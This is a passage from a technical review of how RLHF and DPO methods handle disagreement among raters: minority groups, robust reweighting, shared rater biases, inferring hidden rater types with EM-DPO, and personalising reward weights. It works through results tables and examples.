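In a small test, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive but long reviews. With MaxMin-RLHF, its reviews were both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the test shows that the method can satisfy a minority preference that was lost in pooling, but not how it divides losses between people who want opposite things.

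The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following written descriptions of two groups' tastes, and the researchers varied how many simulated raters came from each group. GPT-4 also judged how often each trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the results for one of three pairs of groups.

| Training | Reward model accuracy, majority | Reward model accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
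|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups equal | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Even at a majority-to-minority ratio of 2 to 1, the shared reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than chance. The minority's win rate was 12 to 16 points higher with MaxMin-RLHF than with the models trained on uneven groups, and the majority's results were not visibly worse.

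However, the users behind the MaxMin-RLHF result seem to have been split evenly between the two groups, so the fairest comparison is with the first row. The minority's advantage there is 8 points, but for the other two pairs of groups it is only 2 or 3. GPT-4 judged answers to just 50 instructions, so differences of that size could easily be chance. The test also does not show what happens when the group that needs protection has supplied little data.

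### Minorities with little data

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, argue that MaxMin-RLHF fails when a minority supplies few comparisons, because it trains each group's reward model only on that group's comparisons. If a minority supplied 100 comparisons out of 10,000, its reward model will be unreliable, and the algorithm will optimise for preferences that the minority doesn't have. When the researchers repeated the GPT-2 test with smaller minorities, the minority came close to parity with the majority only when it supplied about 20% of the data.

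Their remedy is to let groups share what they have in common. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward for group $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y),\, B\,w_u \rangle.$$

The matrix $B$ describes a small number of traits, such as correctness or brevity, and the algorithm learns it from everybody's comparisons. Only the weights $w_u$, which show how much group $u$ cares about each trait, are specific to the group. The algorithm therefore has to estimate only a few weights from the minority's 100 comparisons, instead of a whole reward model.

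According to the researchers' theory, the error in a group's reward model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons from all groups, instead of $1/\sqrt{N_u}$, where $N_u$ is the number from that group alone. For a group that supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the guaranteed limit on the error would be a tenth as large, ignoring constants. But taken literally, the guarantee would also cover a group that supplied no comparisons, even though there would be no data to determine that group's weights. The guarantee is more plausible for the traits that groups share than for what makes a group unusual.

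The researchers tested both methods on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For the reviews, the majority liked brevity, while the minority mostly liked positive reviews but cared somewhat about brevity. For the mathematics problems, both groups cared about correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic ones. The table shows the minority's average score.

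| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Policy trained on the true scores | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

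The results on reviews fit the argument well, since sharing helped at every minority size and helped most when the minority was tiny. The mathematics results fit less well. Sharing helped a great deal when the minority's share was 10% or less, but MaxMin-RLHF did better at 15% and 20%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data to support its own reward model. MaxMin-RLHF also scored higher at 1% than at 5% or 10%, and SharedRep-RLHF's score fell as the minority's share rose. More minority data shouldn't lower either method's score, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the pattern.

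Mukherjee and colleagues used formulas to generate the preferences in both tasks, and built a shared trait into each. A developer can't assume that a real minority has much in common with the majority. If it doesn't, traits learned mostly from the majority may not include the one the minority cares about.

### When nobody recorded the groups

All these methods need groups, either from records or from clustering. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) proposed a method that needs none. It addresses the same cycle as in the earlier Swahili example, in which badly served users leave and the system then learns from those who stay. The method considers every reweighting of the data within a permitted distance of the original, and trains the model on the one where it performs worst. Giving all the weight to one group's data is itself a reweighting.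 A model that performs tolerably under every permitted reweighting therefore also performs tolerably for any group whose reweighting is within that distance, even if the developer doesn't know the group exists.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the idea to DPO. If $P_0$ is the distribution that produced the preference dataset, they look for the model that solves

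$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P,P_0)\le\rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the DPO loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on comparison $z$, and $\rho$ is the permitted distance. An imaginary opponent chooses the distribution $P$ that makes the model look worst, and training prepares the model for it.

The opponent's options depend on how the developer measures distance. Under the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the opponent can only reweight the existing comparisons. Under the Wasserstein distance, it can also alter the comparisons slightly, and larger alterations use up more of the permitted distance. Xu and colleagues approximate the Wasserstein version by adding a penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is large when small changes to the comparisons would greatly change the loss.

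For the KL version, they give each comparison a weight proportional to

$$e^{\ell_i/\tau},$$

where $\ell_i$ is its loss. The temperature $\tau$ takes the place of $\rho$, and a lower temperature gives the opponent more freedom.

Suppose a dataset has ten comparisons. The model predicts eight of them well, with a loss of 0.2 each, and two badly, with a loss of 1.4 each. With $\tau = 1$, the weights before rescaling are $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ and $e^{1.4} \approx 4.06$, so the two badly predicted comparisons receive

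$$\frac{2 \times 4.06}{8 \times 1.22 + 2 \times 4.06} \approx 45\%$$

of the weight, up from 20%. At a temperature of 5 they would receive 24%, and at 0.5 they would receive 73%.

### A minority or a mistake

Whether that helps depends on why the model predicted the two comparisons badly. Suppose all ten comparisons are about the same piece of business advice, and eight raters chose the blunt response while two chose the encouraging one. With ordinary training, the model learns to predict that 80% of people prefer the blunt response. With $\tau = 1$, the extra weight on the two comparisons shrinks as the model gets better at predicting them, and its prediction settles at 67%.

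If the two raters represent a minority that will make up half the users, 67% is closer to the truth than 80%. If they were tired and clicked the wrong button, everyone prefers the blunt response, and the method has moved the model further from the truth. The loss is the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't distinguish them.

The developer can get some idea of which choices were mistakes by asking the raters to judge the same comparisons again. A rater who likes encouragement will probably make the same choice twice, while one who misclicked probably won't. Using recorded groups also helps, because a few misclicks barely change a group's average loss, whereas the KL method can give extra weight to each one.

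### Tests with simulated preferences

Xu and colleagues first tested both versions on GPT-2, with a scoring model that rated how much fear or anger a text expressed. They trained on preferences that mostly favoured fear, then gradually shifted the test preferences towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test resembled the training data but got much worse as the preferences shifted. The robust versions stayed fairly stable and did better than DPO after the shift.

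A second test used a small model from Meta's open Llama family. It was trained on an equal mix of two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and scored on five measures, three of which it hadn't trained on. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five.

On public tests of ability with the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version raised the score for following instructions from 0.62 under DPO to 0.72 or 0.75, depending on the temperature. It raised the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.24 or 0.22, but lowered the multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.34 or 0.36. A mathematics score of 0.03 is so low that ordinary DPO may have damaged the model, in which case some of the gain came from avoiding that damage.

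Scoring models supplied the preferences in these experiments, and no group of people had been overlooked. The experiments are reasonable evidence that the methods work when goals change, but they don't show that a neglected group of raters would be happier with the result.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) is more concerned with new prompts than with new people. It develops robust versions of reward-model training, policy training and DPO. With these methods, models trained on one preference dataset did better on two unfamiliar ones, particularly on reasoning. This matters when future users will ask about different things from the raters, even if their tastes are the same.

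### How far to let the weights move

Mandal and colleagues mainly use total variation distance, which is the easiest to interpret. A permitted distance of 0.1 lets the opponent move up to 10% of the weight from some comparisons to others. In the business-advice example, 76% of the choices in the pool favoured bluntness. The opponent could lower that to 66%, and the trained model would then predict 66%. The actual users preferred bluntness only 41% of the time, so the developer would have needed a distance of 0.35 to include them. Even then, the model would have been indifferent, because 50% lies within the permitted range and is the safest prediction.

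To choose the right distance, the developer therefore needs some idea of how different its users will be, which it didn't know to begin with. It can instead decide how small a group to protect. Under the KL divergence, a group that supplied a share $a$ of the data is at most $\ln(1/a)$ from the whole dataset. This limit is 1.61 for a group with 20% of the data and 4.61 for one with 1%. The reweighting with temperature 1, which raised the combined weight of two comparisons from 20% to 45%, moved a distance of only 0.16, so it protects such groups only partially.

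A distance of 1.61 would cover every group that supplied at least a fifth of the data. It would also cover the worst-predicted fifth of the comparisons, whoever made them, and that fifth is likely to contain most of the labelling mistakes. Xu and colleagues used temperatures from 0.1 down to 0.005 in their tests on Llama models. At 0.005, a comparison gets more than seven times the weight of another whose loss is 0.01 lower, so a setting like that makes sense only if the developer trusts the labels.

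Robust training may also need more data. The researchers prove that with $n$ comparisons, the error in their robust methods shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the guaranteed error would therefore take sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four. Whether a better proof would close that gap is an open question.

### Missing people and shared biases

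People who supplied no comparisons can't be included by changing the weights. The Wasserstein version includes comparisons that nobody made, but only ones close to those in the data.

Reweighting groups also cannot remove a bias that all of them share. If every group chooses the longer of two equally good answers at least 60% of the time, any weighted average of their rates will also be at least 60%. Reweighting individual comparisons can pull that figure towards 50%, but it also weakens preferences that raters hold for good reasons.

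Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested how much a bias shared by raters affects a model trained on their choices. They ended each response in a preference dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a Black or white woman or man. Sixty simulated raters then chose between responses. The raters all favoured one kind of name, and would pick it about seven times in ten when two responses were equally good. The model used each kind of name equally often before training, but used the favoured kind with probability 0.96 after ordinary DPO.

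Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, gives each rater $k$ a number $\theta_k$ for how much they favour a particular attribute. If $u$ is the difference between the two responses' scores under DPO, the probability that the rater prefers response 1 becomes

$$\sigma(u + \theta_k\,\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is 1 if only response 1 has the attribute, $-1$ if only response 2 has it, and 0 otherwise. When a rater chooses a response with a favoured name, the bias explains part of the choice and the model learns less from it. When a rater chooses against their own bias, the model learns more.

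This removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO caused. Ferrara and colleagues also tried it on choices by 227 real raters, who tended to favour longer answers, and it removed about half of the lengthening that DPO produced. In both cases, the answers were judged no worse. The weaker result with real raters is probably the better guide to practice, because the researchers hadn't planted that bias to match their own formula.

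The developer has to name the attribute in advance, so the method can't correct a bias nobody has thought of. When the researchers planted two biases and named only one, the method removed only part of that one and left the other in the model.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that, even for a named attribute, raters' choices reveal how the raters differ from one another but not their average bias. The choices would be exactly the same whether everyone is biased towards long answers or long answers really are better. By default, their method keeps the attribute as common as it was before training, but the developer can instead set a target, such as using women's and men's names equally often. Few people would object to that target for signatures. For length, some raters may have wanted the extra detail, and a developer that treats their preference as a bias overrules them.

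## Finding hidden groups in the ratings

A developer that never recorded its raters' groups may still know which ratings came from the same person. Someone who picked the blunt reply five times in a row probably has different tastes from someone who never picked it, so an algorithm can sort people into groups by their choices alone. MaxMin-RLHF does this while it trains its reward models. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also clusters raters, so that people who each supplied only a few ratings can share a reward model.

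Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, sort the raters and train the language models at the same time. They presented their method, EM-DPO, at the AISTATS conference in May 2026.

### How EM-DPO sorts raters

EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for data that come from several sources when nobody recorded which. The developer guesses how many types of rater there are, $K$, and makes $K$ copies of the starting model, one per type. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

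- calculate the probability that each rater belongs to each type, from how well each copy predicts that rater's choices;
- set each type's estimated share of the raters to the average of those probabilities;
- retrain each copy with DPO on everybody's choices, giving each rater a weight equal to the probability that they belong to that copy's type.

If $s_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$, and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that copy $k$ gives to the $j$-th choice of rater $i$, the probability in the first step is

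$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{s_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} s_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}.$$

Suppose the first copy predicts that a rater will prefer blunt business advice to encouraging advice with probability 0.9, and the second predicts this with probability 0.2. A rater judges three similar pairs and picks the blunt reply twice and the encouraging one once. The probability of these choices is $0.9\times0.9\times0.1=0.081$ under the first copy and $0.2\times0.2\times0.8=0.032$ under the second. If the two types of rater are equally common, this rater belongs to the first type with probability $0.081/0.113\approx0.72$. Training then weights the rater's choices by 0.72 for the first copy and 0.28 for the second.

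If the first type made up 80% of raters, the same three choices would give a probability of 91%. As with the screening comparisons, more ratings per person reduce this pull towards the larger type.

The copies must start out different, because identical copies would predict every choice equally well, give every rater the same probabilities and never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues begin with a rough clustering of the raters, and they acknowledge that the final result can depend on it.

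### One policy for users of unknown type

EM-DPO produces $K$ policies, but a developer that doesn't know a user's type can't tell which one to use. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore merge them into one policy by minimax regret, the rule that keeps the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible. The regret of type $k$ under a policy $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_k}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big],\qquad r_k(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

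where $\pi_k$ is the policy trained for that type. The second formula comes from the algebra behind DPO, whose prompt-only term cancels here too, so the developer doesn't need a separate reward model.

In the business-advice example, take $\beta=1$ and a starting model that gives each reply half the time. Type A's policy is blunt 90% of the time, and the formula puts the blunt reply $\ln 9\approx2.20$ points above the encouraging one for A. Type B's policy is blunt 20% of the time, and B values the encouraging reply 1.39 points more. If the merged policy is blunt with probability $q$, the two regrets are

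$$R_A=2.20\,(0.9-q),\qquad R_B=1.39\,(q-0.2).$$

The regrets are equal at about 0.60 when $q\approx0.63$. Tossing a coin between the two policies would give $q=0.55$ and raise the worst regret to 0.77, for A. The solution favours A because A's members choose more consistently, which the Bradley-Terry model treats as a stronger preference. The sizes of the groups don't enter the calculation.

The full objective also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Solving it directly takes a lot of computing, because the developer has to keep generating answers and scoring them with every policy. Chidambaram and colleagues propose two methods that need less. The first keeps the policies fixed and finds the best lottery between them, which in the example uses A's policy about 61% of the time. The second, which they tested, alternates between training a single policy and raising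 the weight of the types with the largest regret. Going by the times they report, twenty rounds on a seven-billion-parameter model would take about six hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

### A test on survey answers

The researchers tested EM-DPO on opinion surveys from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They simulated 1,500 raters, each of whom answered 32 questions with probabilities that matched the answers in one of those countries. The algorithm's data showed which answers came from the same rater, but not the rater's country. For each country, the researchers then picked the resulting policy that suited it best.

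| Training | Britain (15% of raters) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Separate DPO for each known country | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

The percentages show how often each model predicted the country's choices correctly. Britain, the smallest group, gained about three points from EM-DPO, but Indonesia lost nearly two. Even knowing the countries helped little, so there was not much to gain on this test.

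EM-DPO did better on the reward margin, which measures how strongly a policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. Its margins were 29–39% larger than those of ordinary DPO, and also larger than those of the models trained with known countries. This is probably just because the models had become more confident. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the algorithm found structure within the countries, but they had drawn every rater's answers from the overall distribution for that rater's country, so there was no such structure to find.

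The merging step gave clearer results. The largest regret of any group was 1.73 for the merged policy, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for a random choice among the policies.

### How two options can hide a split

EM-DPO had 32 answers from each rater in that test. Many preference datasets don't show which ratings came from the same person, so the developer in effect has only one comparison per rater.

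Suppose half the raters value responses A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. When choosing between A and B, the first half pick A 88% of the time and the second half 12%, which averages 50%. The other two pairs also average 50%. A developer would see the same averages if no rater preferred any response over another.

A choice among all three gives a different picture. A rater in the first half picks A with probability

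$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}+e^{-2}}\approx0.867,$$

and picks B and C with probabilities of about 0.117 and 0.016. For the second half, A and C change places. Averaging the halves gives 44% for A, 12% for B and 44% for C, whereas indifferent raters would pick each a third of the time.

| Raters | Prefer A to B | Prefer A to C | Prefer B to C | Choose A, B, C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 50% | 50% | 50% | 44%, 12%, 44% |
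| Everyone indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Everyone likes A and C equally, and B less | 79% | 50% | 21% | 44%, 12%, 44% |

The last row shows that one three-way question isn't enough either, because people who all like A and C about 1.3 points more than B would answer it the same way. The developer also needs either the pairwise results or three-way choices between other responses.

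Uneven splits can cause the same problem. If 60% of raters have the first set of values and 40% the second, each pairwise result is the same as if 20% had the first set and 80% were indifferent. A developer might conclude that most people don't mind and follow the 20%, when 40% of its raters want the opposite. A three-way choice would distinguish the two cases, since 36% of raters would pick C in the first and 27% in the second.

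### When three options are enough

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics, where Fox and three co-authors proved it in 2012 for shoppers choosing between products. It assumes that a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that the rater picks among the options with the probabilities used above. The weights differ from person to person. With an unlimited number of raters and only one choice from each, the choices reveal the exact distribution of weights if four conditions hold:

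- each rater chooses from at least three responses;
- the features vary freely over a range around zero, so that the developer can see what happens when each one changes a little and the others don't;
- the prompts and responses a rater sees don't depend on that rater's tastes;
- extreme tastes are rare enough that the averages of the weights' powers are finite and don't grow too fast (the Carleman condition, which normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy).

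The condition about features is hard to meet with written answers. More detailed answers are usually longer, and a developer that never shows raters a short, detailed answer can't tell which of the two qualities they like. The developer also has to know the relevant features in advance. If some raters care whether an answer sounds condescending and the list of features leaves that out, the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover those raters.

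Chidambaram and colleagues also show that a person's weights can be found without three-way choices, from a large and varied set of that person's pairwise comparisons. But this takes at least as many comparisons as there are features, and language models use thousands of features to represent responses. Sorting people into a few types on a single topic takes far fewer comparisons, as the five screening questions about business advice showed.

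Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory by inventing three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and having each simulated rater choose once between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often each model predicted the choices correctly.

| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (its opposite) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 52% | 55% | 65% |
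| EM-DPO, three options | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Separate DPO for each known personality | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third option helped both of the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but the models still performed far worse than they could have with known personalities and plenty of data. Some of the gain may also have come from the extra information that a choice among three options gives over a choice between two. The theorem shows that the hidden groups can be found from the data when there are infinitely many raters, but it doesn't show how well an algorithm will find them with the number of raters a developer can afford.

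Merging also helped less here, with a regret of 3.44 against 4.14 for ordinary DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the regret as almost halved, which is true only compared with a random choice among the policies (6.26). The regret figures cover four groups although the raters had three personalities, so they apparently describe the clusters the algorithm found. A cluster that mixed two opposed personalities could have a low regret even if its members were badly served.

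### What a single policy learns from anonymous comparisons

Even a developer that wants one policy for everybody can't ignore the types if it aims for the highest average reward across raters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons, which don't show who made which choice, can't reveal which response has the highest average.

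Suppose 56% of anonymous choices favour a blunt reply over an encouraging one. Perhaps everybody slightly prefers bluntness and picks it 56% of the time, in which case the blunt reply is 0.24 points ahead on average. Or perhaps four fifths of raters pick it 70% of the time, which means a gap of 0.85 points, and the other fifth pick it only 1% of the time, which means a gap of 4.60 points the other way. The pooled result is again 56%, but the average now favours the encouraging reply:

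$$0.8\times0.85-0.2\times4.60\approx-0.24.$$

Shirali and colleagues credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with the first version of this result, for two responses and two types of rater who always choose what they prefer. Those three researchers used the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended the result to the Bradley-Terry model, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the probability of a choice changes smoothly with the rewards.

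Siththaranjan and his co-authors also worked out what training on pooled comparisons does instead, and Shirali and colleagues adapt their result to DPO. With enough data, DPO ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\text{ preferred to }y')\big].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of the alternatives the developer showed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) treats this as a leading example of a training objective that acts as a voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral.

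The formula includes $D$, so the result depends on which alternatives raters saw. Suppose 60% of raters like a blunt reply best, then an encouraging one, then a vague one. The other 40% like the encouraging reply best, then the vague one, then the blunt one. Everyone always chooses the reply they like better, the blunt and encouraging replies come up equally often, and a reply compared with a copy of itself gets half a win.

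| How often the alternative is the vague reply | Blunt reply's score | Encouraging reply's score | DPO favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | Blunt |
| 33% | 56.7% | 63.3% | Encouraging |

The ranking switches when the vague reply makes up 20% of the alternatives. Almost nobody would choose to release a model that gives the vague reply, yet how often it appears in the dataset determines which of the other two replies ranks higher. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't fix this.

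Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated how much different political groups valued each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear as an alternative. The Borda ranking could change on 306 of the questions (20%), and the top answer on 136 (9%). For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the weight between alternatives was enough to change the ranking. The ranking was therefore stable on most questions, but a chatbot has many more possible replies to a prompt than a survey question has options.

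Borda count can also favour an answer that no group likes much. In one example from the paper, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary ranks first under Borda count but last on average reward. By the paper's figures, it beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time, so DPO would learn a very weak preference for it. Some developers might also prefer the compromise, since average reward gives more weight to strong feelings, which are inferred from how consistently people choose.

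### Collecting ratings that reveal groups

The most useful thing a developer can keep is a code that links each person's ratings. Two ratings per person are enough to estimate how much raters differ, and Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to correct DPO. When raters disagree about how much better one response is, pooling their choices usually pulls the overall preference towards 50%, and the correction undoes part of that. In a small simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the trained policy from the middling responses that DPO had favoured to those with the highest average reward.

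Knowing each rater's type allows an exact solution. If one member of each type judges every comparison, the developer can train only on the comparisons where all types agree. In the business-advice example, A and B both pick the blunt reply 18% of the time ($0.9\times0.2$) and both pick the encouraging one 8% of the time ($0.1\times0.8$). The logarithm of $18/8$ is 0.81, which is the sum of A's gap of 2.20 and B's gap of −1.39, so halving it gives the average gap. This method discards the 74% of comparisons where A and B disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no loss of this kind that trains the policy directly can use the discarded comparisons and still guarantee the right answer. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

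Asking raters to judge a comparison again can expose misclicks, and it also measures how much of their disagreement is lasting. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two different raters disagree with how often one rater gives two different answers. If raters are 80% A and 20% B, two raters drawn at random disagree about the business advice 36% of the time, but a single rater who judges it twice changes their answer only 21% of the time. If everybody picked the blunt reply with probability 0.76, both figures would be 36%, so the gap comes entirely from stable differences between people. The calculation assumes that raters judge afresh the second time. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, so the developer should leave some time between the two judgements.

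An even split can also mean that raters have no preference and chose an answer because the form required one. Saravanan and colleagues recommend letting some raters abstain, since neither ordinary nor repeated comparisons show how many would. A developer has reason to adapt answers to different people if the disagreement is lasting, and to average the labels if it comes from random error. Widespread abstention suggests that the developer should ask a better question. In simulations, 512 ordinary labels on a question, with up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 labels that allowed abstention, were enough to tell these cases apart reliably. Few preference datasets have so many labels on one comparison, so a developer could collect them for a few important questions or pool labels across similar ones.

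These measures cost fairly little. At the same pay and speed as in the earlier examples, 2,000 repeated judgements cost about $930. Offering three responses costs more because raters have more to read. If each choice takes 50% longer, a budget for 60,000 pairwise comparisons buys 40,000 three-way choices. But some developers already collect richer data and then split it into pairs. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at once. A developer that stores such a ranking whole keeps the extra information at no extra cost.

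Rater codes carry a privacy risk. Even without names, a thousand choices about religion, sex and politics may reveal a rater's beliefs, and perhaps their identity to someone who knows them. With three-way choices, under the theorem's conditions, a developer can learn how tastes are distributed from one choice per person, so it doesn't need to track individual raters. It can't learn which type a particular rater belongs to this way. A developer could use three-way choices for sensitive topics and codes for the rest, storing the list that matches codes to names separately and deleting it after paying the raters.

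Linked ratings also give a developer more choices later. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes, like the three-option theorem, that each person's preferences are weights on known features. It shows how a developer with an estimate of each person's weights can maximise average welfare while limiting how much any person or group loses. The developer could also change how much each person counts without collecting new ratings, which a pooled dataset doesn't allow.

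### What a cluster stands for

EM-DPO assumes that raters come in a fixed number of types, but Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences more likely lie on a spectrum. If people's taste for bluntness varies smoothly, two clusters will divide them somewhere near the middle, and two raters just either side of the line may have more in common with each other than with the rest of their clusters. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) avoids this split by giving each person a position in a continuous space, which a network estimates from their ratings. A developer using this method who wants to protect the worst-served group would still have to decide where a group begins and ends.

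Someone also has to choose the number of clusters. Chidambaram and colleagues tried several numbers on a validation set and settled on four for both tests, although the raters in one test had only three personalities between them. They built the validation set from groups they had created. To build one, a real developer would need detailed ratings from a small but diverse set of people, and couldn't be sure that the set included members of a group the developer had never heard of. The number of clusters affects the merged policy because minimax regret protects every cluster equally, however few people it contains. Too few clusters will merge a minority into a larger group, while too many may lead the policy to accommodate a handful of raters who have odd tastes or rate carelessly.

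Small clusters are also easy to exploit. Park and colleagues warn that raters may misreport their preferences to influence the model. Under minimax regret, a few dozen people who agreed to answer alike could form their own cluster and change the policy as much as a genuine group many times larger.

Calculating each rater's type also relies on the developer assigning prompts independently of type. That is realistic when the developer assigns prompts at random, but not when people rate answers to their own questions. If farmers rate only answers about farming and accountants rate only answers about tax, no rater covers both subjects. The algorithm might find one group that prefers blunt answers and another that prefers gentle ones within each subject, but it would have no basis for matching the farming groups to the tax groups.

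Even a stable, well-separated cluster may have no special claim to protection. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a simulation with three hidden groups of 20 raters, one preferring short answers, one long answers and one technical answers. People who like short answers have an interest in getting them, but they aren't obviously owed the same protection as people whose questions about medicines a model misunderstands. Other clusters may not reflect preferences at all. For example, raters who always pick the first response to save time would form a very consistent cluster. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings express stable preferences, some express weak ones that depend on how the developer asked, and some express none.

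The opposite error, missing a real group, is more serious. Wheelchair users may disagree with each other about tone and length as much as anyone else does, and share a distinct view only on travel, housing and a few other subjects. If those subjects make up 1% of the prompts, an algorithm that sorts people by all their choices will probably group wheelchair users by how much detail they like. A developer can look for such groups by clustering people by their ratings on one subject at a time, and can ask the people in each cluster why they chose as they did. The developer would still have to decide which subjects to examine.

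## Leaving the choice until the users are known

A developer that can't be sure of finding every group in its ratings can leave part of the decision until later. It can learn what people like from the choices they make when they start using the system. Once a hospital or a bank adopts the system, the developer can find out whom it affects there. Some researchers use this information to adjust the reward model to each user. Others propose organisations that would adapt a general model to one field.

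### Fitting weights to a newcomer

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, assume that people judge answers by the same qualities but care about them to different degrees. They write the reward for person $h$ as

$$r_h(x,y)=\langle \phi(x,y),w_h\rangle=\phi_1(x,y)\,w_{h,1}+\dots+\phi_d(x,y)\,w_{h,d}.$$

Each feature $\phi_i$ measures one quality of a response, and the weight $w_{h,i}$ is how much this person likes or dislikes that quality. SharedRep-RLHF uses a similar formula with one set of weights per group.

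The developer can learn the features and the raters' weights together from ordinary comparisons, as long as a code shows which comparisons came from the same rater. Raters don't have to name the qualities they care about. When a new user arrives, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights, using a simple logistic regression.

Suppose training has produced two features. One is 1 for a blunt answer and 0 for an encouraging one, and the other is 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a brief one. A new user compares ten pairs that differ only in bluntness and picks the blunt answer twice. In ten pairs that differ only in detail, she picks the detailed answer seven times. Her weights are $\ln(2/8)\approx-1.39$ for bluntness and $\ln(7/3)\approx0.85$ for detail. A blunt, detailed answer scores the sum of these weights, $-0.54$, and an encouraging, brief one scores 0,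 so the predicted probability that she prefers the blunt, detailed answer is $\sigma(-0.54)\approx0.37$. She never compared such a pair, but the developer can predict her choice by adding the weights estimated from her other comparisons.

The system can use these scores without retraining the language model. It generates several answers to her question and returns the one that scores highest with her weights.

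### How many comparisons it takes

Barreto and colleagues tested this with invented people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable qualities, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. The model didn't receive this list and had to learn its own features from the choices of 60 raters. The researchers then adapted it to 500 new users and measured how often it predicted their choices correctly.

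| Comparisons from each new user | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |
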